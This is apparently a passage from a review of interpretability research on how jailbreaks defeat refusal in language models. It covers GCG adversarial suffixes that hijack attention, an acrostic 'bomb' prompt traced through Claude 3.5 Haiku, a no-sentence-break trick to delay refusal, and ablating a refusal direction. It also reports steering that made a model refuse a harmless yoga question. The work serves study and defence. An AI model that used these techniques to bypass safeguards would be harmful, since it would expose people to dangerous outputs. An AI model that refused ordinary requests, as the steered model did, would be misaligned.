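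These results apply only to the prompts compared. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre locates the components that deal with the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian locates those that deal with language. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different altered prompts and output measures can lead to different interpretations, and gave tentative evidence that some alterations push a model into abnormal states. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), therefore looks for a pattern of results in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

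### What attribution patching can miss

Attribution patching only estimates these effects, so researchers can use it to decide where to look but not to establish a cause. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the scores from exact patching and made effects look about twice as large as they were. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important components in 14 combinations of model and task, and found that it ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by exact patching but 27th by the estimate.

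*AtP* identifies two ways important components can receive low scores. In one, a component raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. The gradient adds the two effects, which can nearly cancel and leave an unreliable remainder.

Attribution patching can also fail when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already gives almost all its weight to one token. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens with scores of 8 and 0. The softmax gives the first a weight of 0.9997, where the curve is almost flat. Cutting that token's score from 8 to 0 would lower its weight by about 0.5, but the first-order estimate of the drop is only about 0.003. A suffix that captured nearly all of a head's attention would saturate it, so attribution patching could miss the heads that the suffix had captured.

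Correcting only the suspicious estimates reduces the risk. On GPT-2, Zhang and Wang got 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation. The most detailed study of GCG suffixes, however, relies on knockout and exact patching.

### The route from the suffix to the reply

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) worked mainly with Gemma2-2B. They ran GCG on 300 harmful instructions, one at a time, and added strings from intermediate steps of the search, for a total of 1,200 suffixes. They combined these with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A trained classifier graded each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes.

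GCG had optimised each suffix for a single instruction, yet most worked on more than 2% of the full set of instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality. They wanted to know how the suffixes worked and why some were much more universal than others.

The order of the tokens is important here. A chat model doesn't start its reply straight after the user's last word. The software first inserts a few fixed template tokens, which end the user's turn and open the model's:

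request → suffix → template tokens → reply.

When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix in every layer, almost all of 1,000 previously successful attacks failed. Blocking other routes, such as the direct one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, stopped the attacks only occasionally.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the suffix can't change how the model represents the request, and it can influence the first token of the reply only through the template tokens. If attention from the template tokens to the suffix is blocked, the model should begin its reply much as it would without the suffix.

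In control experiments, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with various tokens, including an affirmative word, and let the model continue. Later tokens in the reply could still attend to the suffix directly, but the knockout still defeated almost every attack. With a longer affirmative opening, the knockout defeated more than 60% of attacks for most suffixes. The suffix's effect through the template tokens must therefore go beyond making the model start by agreeing.

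Next they tried to make failed attacks succeed. They collected 300 pairs of prompts, each pair sharing an instruction, in which one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. They ran each failed prompt, replacing the attention outputs at the template tokens in every layer with those from the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, and slightly more did when the patch also covered the first few tokens of the reply.

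The architecture also explains part of this result. The template tokens have the same embeddings in both prompts, and MLPs process each position separately, so copying every attention output recreates the successful run's residual stream at those positions, and the first token of the reply has to match. In the experiment, the model usually went on to comply even though every later token could attend to the failed prompt, so the outcome of most of these attacks was largely settled before the model wrote anything.

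The copied outputs also include information that the template tokens took from the request, so patching alone doesn't isolate the suffix's contribution. The knockout does isolate it, although it also affects the other weights. The two experiments are much more convincing together than either is alone, and they come close to the pattern that *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides independent evidence for why these tokens may matter so much. It found that in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other model families, the template tokens that open the model's turn carry a strong signal of whether the content is harmful, which a simple linear classifier can read. If refusal depends on the information at those tokens, an attack can succeed by changing that information.

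### The dominance score

To measure how far a suffix controls the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues split up the attention output at the last of them. In any one layer, this output is a vector y, the sum of a contribution yᵢ from each token i that the position can read. To get yᵢ, each head applies a linear transformation to the token's vector and multiplies the result by its attention weight, and the module adds up the results across heads. For a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, the dominance score is

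dominance of T = (sum of yᵢ over the tokens in T) · y / ‖y‖².

It is the share of the attention output that comes from T, measured along the direction of the total output. The shares of all tokens add up to one.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and y were (4, 2), made up as follows:

| Tokens | Contribution | Contribution · y | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 14 | 0.7 |
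| Request | (−0.5, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | (1.5, 0) | 6 | 0.3 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 20 | 1 |

The request's contribution here is nonzero but at a right angle to the total, so it scores zero. Later layers might still use it. A low dominance score therefore means that the tokens did little to set the overall direction of the output, but the model may still have used them.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text, each added to the same 30 harmful instructions: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, style requests, forceful demands for a harmless opening, and a hand-written jailbreak. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, successful GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds, while the request scored far lower than usual. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated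 after layer 15. The researchers call this hijacking.

GCG suffixes also scored unusually high when the instruction was harmless, so the effect doesn't depend on a harmful request. The scores varied widely among GCG attacks that failed.

### Why a correlation of 0.55 is moderate evidence

If hijacking explains why suffixes work, more universal suffixes should hijack more strongly. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 350 suffixes of varied universality, averaged each one's dominance over a set of instructions, and compared the ranking by dominance with the ranking by universality. At layer 20 the rank correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The first and last layers showed no correlation.

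Squaring the correlation of 0.55 gives 0.30, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality rankings. The most universal suffixes all had very high dominance, but the overall relationship is too weak to predict how well a particular suffix will work. The 350 suffixes came from at most 300 runs of GCG, so some are variants of each other rather than independent examples, which probably makes the confidence interval a little too narrow.

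Layer 20 also had one of the strongest correlations among the many layers tested, which could have inflated the figure. To guard against this, the researchers compared layers on ten instructions, then checked the result on 20 others and found a similar correlation. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the correlation at the best layer was 0.62, though with only 100 suffixes.

The correlation between dominance and universality persisted when the researchers used only prompts that the model had refused. They also computed the dominance score from the prompt alone, before the model had generated any text. These checks rule out the explanation that dominance is high merely because the attack is succeeding. They don't show that greater dominance causes greater universality, since some other property of a suffix could produce both. Changing the dominance directly is a better test of causation.

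### Hijacking suppression

Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore tried reducing the effect. Their method, hijacking suppression, takes every contribution from the user's tokens to the template tokens, across all heads and layers, and multiplies the 1% with the highest attention weights by 0.1. It works without identifying which tokens belong to a suffix, or whether the prompt contains one, so it can run on every prompt.

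They tested it on three models, with 1,500 attack prompts for each. They measured ordinary usefulness with AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% → 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% → 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
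| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The researchers built each test set from 60% successful attacks, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so the 60% starting point doesn't measure how vulnerable the models were. The reductions are still large, at about 84%, 73% and 61% of the original successes, and usefulness fell by about two points or less.

These results support a causal role for the strongest contributions, and so for hijacking. They are weaker evidence of security, because GCG produced all the test suffixes without the defence in place, and an attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that work despite it. Ben-Tov and colleagues also used the same finding to strengthen the attack, raising the average universality of its suffixes on all three models.

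### Does the account hold for other attacks?

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied one family of attacks, mostly on one small model. Other work suggests that they found part of a broader pattern, but that attention to the request isn't always the deciding factor.

In support, *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that attention to the unsafe request falls during several kinds of jailbreak and in several models, and that two existing defences worked better the more they restored that attention. This is suggestive, but a fall in attention can be either a cause or a consequence of a successful attack, as the sycophancy example shows.

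Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found an exception in *Beyond Suffixes*. When they placed the optimised tokens before the request, attention in most layers stayed on the request even though the attacks succeeded. When they placed the tokens after the request, attention to them was higher in the later layers, as expected. They measured attention weights from the reply rather than dominance at the template tokens, so the two studies aren't directly comparable.

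Token order may explain the exception. A suffix can't alter the model's representation of the request, because the request's tokens can't attend to tokens that come after them. Tokens placed before the request can alter that representation, so the template tokens might attend to the request as usual and still receive changed information. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they conclude that attention-based accounts depend on position and need support from other internal evidence.

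In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied several attack methods, including GCG, on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They kept only cases in which the model refused the original request but answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attempts produced 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction.

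Successful attacks suppressed about 20 vulnerable attention heads in each model, mostly in the early layers, while a similar number in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of the vulnerable heads on ordinary harmful requests, compliance rose from about zero to 95% on Llama-3 and 82% on Llama-2. Suppressing about 20 random heads raised compliance to only 4% and 10%, respectively. Suppressing the vulnerable heads is therefore enough to defeat refusal, though Yin and colleagues add that real attacks may also work in other ways.

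The attack itself may help to sustain the signal of harm in the middle layers, which would explain how the signal survives when a hijacking suffix almost eliminates the request's influence. Yin and colleagues traced each head's activity back to individual tokens. They found that the attack's own tokens strongly suppressed the vulnerable heads and strongly activated the resilient ones, while the request's tokens contributed similar amounts to both. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by measuring the request's reduced influence and the persistent signal on the same suffixes.

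A third line of work studies where the activations end up rather than which tokens moved them there. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of four models and tested them on requests they hadn't been optimised for. Of the suffix properties they measured, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction. With the other properties at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in this push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 21 to 37 on the other three models. Semantic similarity between the original and new requests predicted little.

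The two accounts fit together if hijacking produces the push. Ben-Tov and colleagues found some support for this when they measured the suffix's contribution along a single direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. That contribution correlated with universality much as the dominance score had.

The largest gap in this evidence is the role of MLP layers. The dominance score covers only attention outputs, and Yin and colleagues also left MLPs out of their main analysis. MLPs transform the information that attention brings to the template tokens, so they may contribute much to turning a hijacked input into a compliant reply. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) examined MLP features in hand-written jailbreaks, but only four of its 30 attacks succeeded, and ablating the top three features stopped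 none of the four.

Model size is another gap, because the main experiments used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but found so few successful attacks that they treat the result as a supplementary check.

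## What did tracing a hand-written jailbreak through Claude reveal?

The studies of GCG suffixes followed attention, mostly in small open models, and largely left out the MLPs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, March 2025) instead took attention as given and split the MLP computation of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into millions of features. It then traced how these features led to particular replies, including one to a short jailbreak written by hand.

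### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph maps the features that contributed to one output token on one prompt, with an edge for each feature's direct effect on another. Building one starts with a substitute for the model's MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, use a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reads an activation vector and rebuilds the same vector. A transcoder reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer l is therefore a sum over all layers up to l:

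ŷ(l) = D(1,l)·a(1) + D(2,l)·a(2) + … + D(l,l)·a(l),

where a(k) lists the feature strengths at layer k and the matrix D(k,l) says what those features write to layer l. Training penalises wrong predictions and also penalises feature activity, so that few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

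To study one prompt, the researchers run the real model and copy its attention patterns and rescaling factors into the substitute as fixed numbers. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, so that on this prompt the substitute's output matches the real model's exactly. With all of this held fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t.

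The weights of the edges coming into a feature add up to its total input. Each weight is computed from a gradient, as in attribution patching, but here the first-order estimate is exact for the substitute model because the researchers froze the nonlinear parts. It is not guaranteed to be exact for the real model, which is still nonlinear.

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A feature that promotes "Austin" might receive input from a "Texas" feature (activation 2, weight 1.5), a "say a capital" feature (activation 1, weight 2) and an error node that contributes −0.5. Each feature's edge is its activation times its weight, so the three edges are 3, 2 and −0.5, which total 4.5. A researcher can trace the "Texas" feature back to the word "Dallas", but can't interpret the error node or trace it back any further, because it has no incoming edges.

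Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers next prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A is the matrix of these scaled values, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives each node's total influence on the output. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. Researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand, which is slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes to automate this step.

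The result is a hypothesis about the substitute model, and the researchers test it by changing features in the real one. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas example and added "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Some checks of predicted effects on other features are less informative, because the intervention method holds the layers it changes at preset values, which makes those effects certain to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important test.

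There are two reasons to be cautious about any single graph. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the substitute and the real model had responded in broadly similar ways one layer after a change (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. The graphs also gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the published cases are a selection of successes.

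### How Claude refused the plain question

Claude 3.5 Haiku usually began a refusal with "I", so the researchers could trace refusals back from that token. When a user asked directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activated features for making a bomb. Features for requests about dangerous weapons activated next, followed by general features for harmful requests and refusals, which made "I" more likely.

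Lindsey and colleagues found a similar structure in connections across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, which mostly respond to ordinary text, feed into features for harmful requests in general, which mostly respond in conversations with an assistant. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This fits the idea that the model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and fine-tuning later connects them to refusal. The model's refusal of the plain question also depended on combining the topic with what the user wanted done.

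### Why the disguised request got through

The jailbreak gave Claude a nonsense phrase of four words whose initials spell "bomb". It told Claude to put the first letters together and explain how to make what they spelled, answering immediately without reasoning step by step. Claude wrote the word, gave one sentence of general information, then wrote "However" and declined to give details. The attack's partial success made it useful to study because the same reply contains both compliance and refusal.

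The graph suggested that Claude did not recognise the danger before it wrote the word "bomb". Separate groups of features each took the initial of one word and promoted outputs with that letter in the right place. Their effects added up in the output probabilities, but the model had no internal representation of a bomb until it had written the word. It also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the ending, as one might expect if it was assembling the word from separate letters.

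Claude still didn't refuse after it had written the word, even though the word was now part of its input. The two most relevant harmful-request features reached only about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain question. The features for making a bomb stayed inactive until a few tokens later, when Claude restated the request in its own words, and then rose to about 80% of their level on the plain question. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model had the topic from its own reply and the request for instructions from the user's prompt, but that its attention had not combined them.

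The graph alone couldn't establish this, because it shows only active features and the puzzle was why certain features were inactive. So the researchers switched on one of the "make a bomb" features at the decoded word, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately. On its own, this result might show only that a large enough disturbance causes a refusal. But when the researchers boosted features that respond to the word "bomb" in general, no strength made refusal the most likely outcome, and its probability never rose above 6%.

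### Committed until the end of the sentence

By the time Claude had restated the request, it was representing the request as harmful, yet it carried on. The chance of it breaking off to refuse at that point was about 5%. One word into the instructions, it backed out in about 30% of continuations. After it had named a first ingredient, almost every likely continuation kept listing ingredients until the clause or sentence ended. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to stay consistent and grammatical.

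Claude became more likely to refuse after a full stop, because features that mark the start of a new sentence combined with the harmful-request features to promote "However". This suggests that prompting the model to write without sentence breaks should delay the refusal, and the researchers found that such a prompt was somewhat more effective as a jailbreak.

Testing the mechanism by ablation gave a more complicated result. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept attention frozen, Claude mostly refused anyway, opening with "I" instead of "However". When they made the same change but let attention respond, Claude kept complying. The features matter, apparently because they change where the model attends, which an attribution graph doesn't explain. The dominance score has the opposite gap.

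This jailbreak also took effect later than most of the GCG attacks that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied, which were largely settled before the model wrote anything. Claude could still have refused or complied several words into its reply to the initials prompt. A defence that checks a request only before the model starts writing would have had little to detect, because the model hadn't yet formed the harmful concept.

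### The failed attack that made Claude refuse more

The team had also traced the same request with the word disguised as four separate capital letters, which Claude refused. They had picked it as a comparison case, expecting it to fall somewhere between the plain question and the successful jailbreak. The next month, they described their findings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of early results that asks readers to treat them like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

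The graph showed a familiar sequence in which the model joined the letters into the word "bomb", the word activated bomb and weapon features, and these activated harmful-request features. But the researchers found no active features specific to making a bomb, and "make" contributed only weakly, to one early harmful-request feature. This suggested that Claude would still refuse if that word changed, so they replaced "make" with "detect", which made the request harmless. Claude refused in almost the same words, wrongly implying that the user had asked how to create a bomb.

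Comparing the different versions shows that the spaced-out letters were responsible:

| How the prompt gave the word | Request to make one | Request to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Written normally | Refused | Answered |
| As the initials of a phrase | Partly answered, then stopped | Answered |
| As separate letters | Refused | Refused |

Even a short, plain question about detection brought a refusal once the word appeared as separate letters. The disguise made Claude more likely to refuse than an ordinary question did. Someone who saw only the two refusals in the left-hand column would have no reason to suspect different causes. The graph suggested that the causes differed, and anyone with access to the chat window could then have confirmed it. This is perhaps the best evidence in either study that tracing was worth the effort, since it led to a surprising prediction about behaviour that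 turned out to be right.

The researchers next traced the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal. According to the graph, the model produced it by combining the concept of a bomb with a tendency, once it has started refusing, to name something it would refuse to do. They tested this by setting groups of features to −10 times their normal activation. Suppressing the features that promote the word "bomb" cut the activity of those promoting "making" to 1% of its original level, and Claude declined to identify people or groups, which it does refuse to do. Suppressing the refusal features eliminated the "making" activity, and Claude named bomb detection, which the user had asked about. Grammatical pressure, which had kept the successful jailbreak going, seems here to have committed the model to a refusal that didn't fit the question.

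### Where the trail ended

These findings don't explain why separate letters triggered a refusal. One bomb feature fed several of the harmful-request features, but it was more active on the plain question about detecting bombs, which Claude answered, so it can't be the whole cause. When the researchers traced the early harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that the spacing resembled jailbreaks Claude had learned to refuse in training, but found no feature for disguised text to support this.

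Ameisen and colleagues describe a similar dead end in tracing Claude's refusal of a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malicious software. Nearly every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node. They point out that a transcoder is likely to predict activations poorly on text unlike its training data. Many jailbreaks consist of such text. A gibberish suffix from GCG would presumably cause the same problem, so the method may be weakest on the attacks that most need explaining.

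Feature labels could also mislead readers. In the published graph for the failed attack, some features seemed to be about making bombs, which contradicts the researchers' account. A reader would infer each feature's label from the passages that activated it most in a public dataset, and that dataset was too narrow. When the team wrote more varied prompts, they found that one of these features represented the word or idea of a bomb in any context. It reached 115% of its highest value in the dataset on a username containing the letters "bomb" and 112% on a request for a meme about a bomb emoji, but only 89% on a phrase about making a bomb.

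A second feature was harder to label. It responded about as much to the title of a notorious manual as to a direct question about making a bomb, which suggested that it represented harmful requests in general. Anthropic's researchers recommend testing features on new prompts, written by hand or generated by a method such as fluent dreaming, which is EPO's search for readable prompts. A search method adapted from jailbreaking would then help check the feature labels in an explanation of a jailbreak.

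### Seven kinds of attack on five models

Two other projects looked for patterns across many attacks. At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, reported on seven kinds of jailbreak in five open models from the Llama and Vicuna families, with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, and then measured how safe each jailbreak appeared to be at each layer. Separately, they looked for the components that contribute most to refusing or agreeing. Each component's refusal score is

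(its contribution to a refusal word such as "Sorry") − (its contribution to an agreeing word such as "Sure").

In Llama-2-7B, one attention head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and another in layer 26 for agreement. He and colleagues scaled each head's activity so that 1 is its normal level on the kind of prompt it responds to. These are some of the results for that model:

| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
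|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Request nested in layers of fiction | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Automatically varied templates | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| GCG suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Prompt refined by other models | 0.98 | 1.00 |

In the paper's measurements, the attacks worked in different ways, though it concludes that all of them suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Nested fiction did both. The varied templates mainly weakened refusal. GCG raised agreement but left the refusal head at full strength, so words like "Sure" and "Sorry" could both rank among the most likely openings. Even one small model seems to have at least three routes to a compliant reply.

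The study's main quantitative result is a correlation of 0.64 to 0.79, across the five models, between how safe the probes rated a jailbreak and how far it shifted these heads. That is fairly strong, but the two measures aren't independent. He and colleagues chose the refusal and agreement words by their closeness to the probe's direction, then used those words to choose the heads, so some correlation was likely from the start. They also caution that their probes' accuracy isn't causal evidence.

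The refusal score measures only a component's direct contribution to the output words, so it favours late layers. An early head that affects refusal through later components would score close to zero. This may be why He and colleagues found the important heads in late layers of Llama-2-7B, while Yin and colleagues, who measured contributions to the refusal direction, found the vulnerable heads mostly in early layers of the same model.

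The study also followed the heads and probes token by token. Under some attacks the model answered immediately, while under others it refused at first and then complied. In one reply that began with a refusal, the refusal head was strongly active during the apology and faded before the model answered. Claude did the opposite with the initials prompt, complying first and refusing later. In both cases, analyzing only the first token would have given the wrong idea of how the reply ended.

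### Comparing graphs in pairs

The second project applied attribution graphs to many attacks. Wagle and colleagues built one graph for a harmless prompt and another for a jailbreak, matched features between the two, and measured the differences in four ways. Three of the measures counted the features that had no match, those that weakened, and those that newly appeared. The fourth, path rerouting, measured how much the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed in strength under attack.

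Only path rerouting correlated significantly with success (0.461 over 30 pairs, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.72). The correlation came mostly from attacks that start with a harmless topic and drift by association to a harmful one. Among 11 such prompts, a threshold of 0.8 separated all four successes from all seven failures, but the researchers picked the threshold after seeing the results.

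When Wagle and colleagues ran the same analysis on 500 new pairs, path rerouting was zero for every pair, even though 42 of the attacks succeeded. The harmless and harmful prompts in these pairs were about unrelated subjects, so their graphs had no matching paths to compare. The team fairly describes this as a limit on where the measure applies. It also points to a weakness in the original 30 pairs, each of which compared a jailbreak with a harmless question. A difference between the graphs could come from the attack or from the change of subject. Lindsey and colleagues had a better comparison, the same harmful request with and without the disguise.

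The graphs also covered at most the first ten of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, so they excluded both heads that He and colleagues singled out in that model. In each successful attack, Wagle and colleagues ablated three features that together carried only about 15% of the activity the attack had added. Because the ablations targeted so little of that activity, their failure to restore a refusal is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the attack's effect is spread across many features. The paper's abstract also mentions several models and improved robustness, but the experiments cover one model and no intervention stopped an attack.

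### How far does one traced prompt generalise?

Lindsey and colleagues note that jailbreaks vary a great deal and that the mechanism behind one may not apply to others. They present their case studies only as proof that a mechanism exists in some context. The initials prompt was fragile even on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing one of its four words with another that began with the same letter made the model highly likely to refuse soon after restating the request.

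Outside evidence suggests that such prompts are unusually specific. Angell et al. (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that jailbreaks in which the model plays a persona carry over to other models far more often than those that encode the request in a cipher. They suggest that ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. Hiding a word in initials is much closer to a cipher than to a persona, so the letter-by-letter assembly inside Claude may reveal little about how a role-play succeeds. The instruction to answer without reasoning may also matter, because a model that first worked through the puzzle in writing would have the decoded word in its context before it began to answer.

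The second half of the mechanism, Claude's difficulty in stopping once it has started to answer, seems more likely to be general. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to attacks that start the model's response with the opening words of a compliant answer, which work on the same principle without disguising the request. But Ben-Tov and colleagues' control experiments with GCG showed that an affirmative opening isn't always enough for an attack to succeed.

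Different attacks could also share a mechanism further inside the model. Ball et al. (2026) extracted a direction in activation space from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could counteract quite different classes, which they think suggests a common mechanism. They consider whether that mechanism is the suppression of harmfulness features. The traced prompt fits this explanation only loosely. Claude's harmful-request features were weak at first because the model hadn't yet put the request together, and they became active while it was still complying. The GCG results in Llama-2-7B are harder to reconcile with it, since the refusal head stayed at full strength. If one direction counteracts many attacks, it may act at a later stage, after their different routes have converged.

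## Is refusal controlled by a single direction?

If different attacks converge on one stage inside the model, the refusal direction is the natural candidate. The claim that a single direction controls refusal dates from 2024. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that, in small open models, one direction is enough to switch refusals of harmful requests on or off. They have also found other directions that work about as well, and some kinds of refusal that no single direction seems to control.

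### Steering with a difference of means

To find a refusal direction, a researcher runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the activation vector at the same place in the model each time. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts).

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each prompt and leaves the consistent differences between the sets, some of which may be irrelevant. For example, if the harmful requests were also shorter, r would partly represent length.

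Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average to (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1), which average to (2, 1). The difference between the averages, r, is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the vector of length 1 in the same direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose this toy model refuses whenever the two numbers add up to more than 6.

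The first experiment adds the direction to a harmless prompt's activation:

x′ = x + r.

Adding the direction moves a harmless prompt from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The sum of its coordinates rises from 3 to 10, so the model refuses. This is evidence that the direction is sufficient to cause a refusal.

The second experiment removes the direction from a harmful prompt's activation:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂.

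The product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along the direction. For a harmful prompt at (5, 5), it is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7 times r̂, which is (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6). The coordinates now sum to 0.2, so the model answers. This is evidence that the direction is necessary for refusal, because the model stopped refusing when it was removed.

Both experiments succeed here even though r isn't quite the direction the toy model uses. The model's rule weights the two numbers equally, which gives the direction (1, 1), while r is (3, 4). Both experiments can therefore succeed with more than one direction.

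### Thirteen chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both experiments on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the difference of means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gives a different vector at each place in the model, so they tested the vectors on separate prompts and kept the one that controlled refusal best with little other change in behaviour.

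The main tests used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction made them give answers that a separate safety classifier judged unsafe. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, sometimes with invented reasons. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be dangerous.

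Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities, and most models' scores on general exams barely changed. But the largest model in each family lost between 1 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Arditi and colleagues suggest the drop occurred because the test's questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to topics the models refuse.

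"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" calls its result an existence proof and acknowledges that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. Choosing the best of many candidate directions is a reasonable way to show that a direction controlling refusal exists, but it can't show that there is only one.

A further test suggested that the direction isn't always necessary for refusal. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 80% of 159 harmful requests on their own, but with only 23% when the prompt also contained the model's default safety instructions. The Qwen models showed no such gap, and further analysis suggested that the wording of the instructions didn't fully explain the gap in Llama-2 7B.

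Arditi and colleagues also examined a single adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Just before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction in the unchanged and random-suffix runs. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This was an early observation of attention hijacking.

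### Predicting which suffixes transfer

Ball and colleagues studied when suffixes transfer, meaning that they work on a prompt or model they were not optimised for. Their best predictor of success was a suffix's push away from the refusal direction. Suppose a suffix moves the toy model's harmful prompt from (5, 5) to (3.6, −0.2). The prompt's extent along the direction falls from 7 to 2, so the push is 5. The prompt also moves 2 units at a right angle to the direction, a movement that Ball and colleagues call the orthogonal shift.

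They combined the push, the orthogonal shift and the prompt's original extent along the direction to predict whether each of 990,000 pairings of a suffix with a new prompt would succeed. For transfer between models, they used 9,900 pairings. The table shows how much of the variation in success these measures explained:

| Suffix optimised on | Tested on | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Same model | 69% |
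| Llama 2 7B | Same model | 59% |
| Vicuna 13B | Same model | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Same model | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 3B | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 4% |

By comparison, similarity of meaning between prompts explained at most 5% in any model. Refusal geometry is therefore a good predictor within three of the four models and a weaker one between models. None of its effects on transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 was significant, probably because so few of those attacks succeeded. Results from two small models are also weak evidence about transfer to commercial systems.

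Movement away from the refusal direction doesn't fully explain jailbreak success, even within one model. With the other measures held fixed, a larger shift orthogonal to that direction made success more likely on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less likely on Vicuna and Llama 2.

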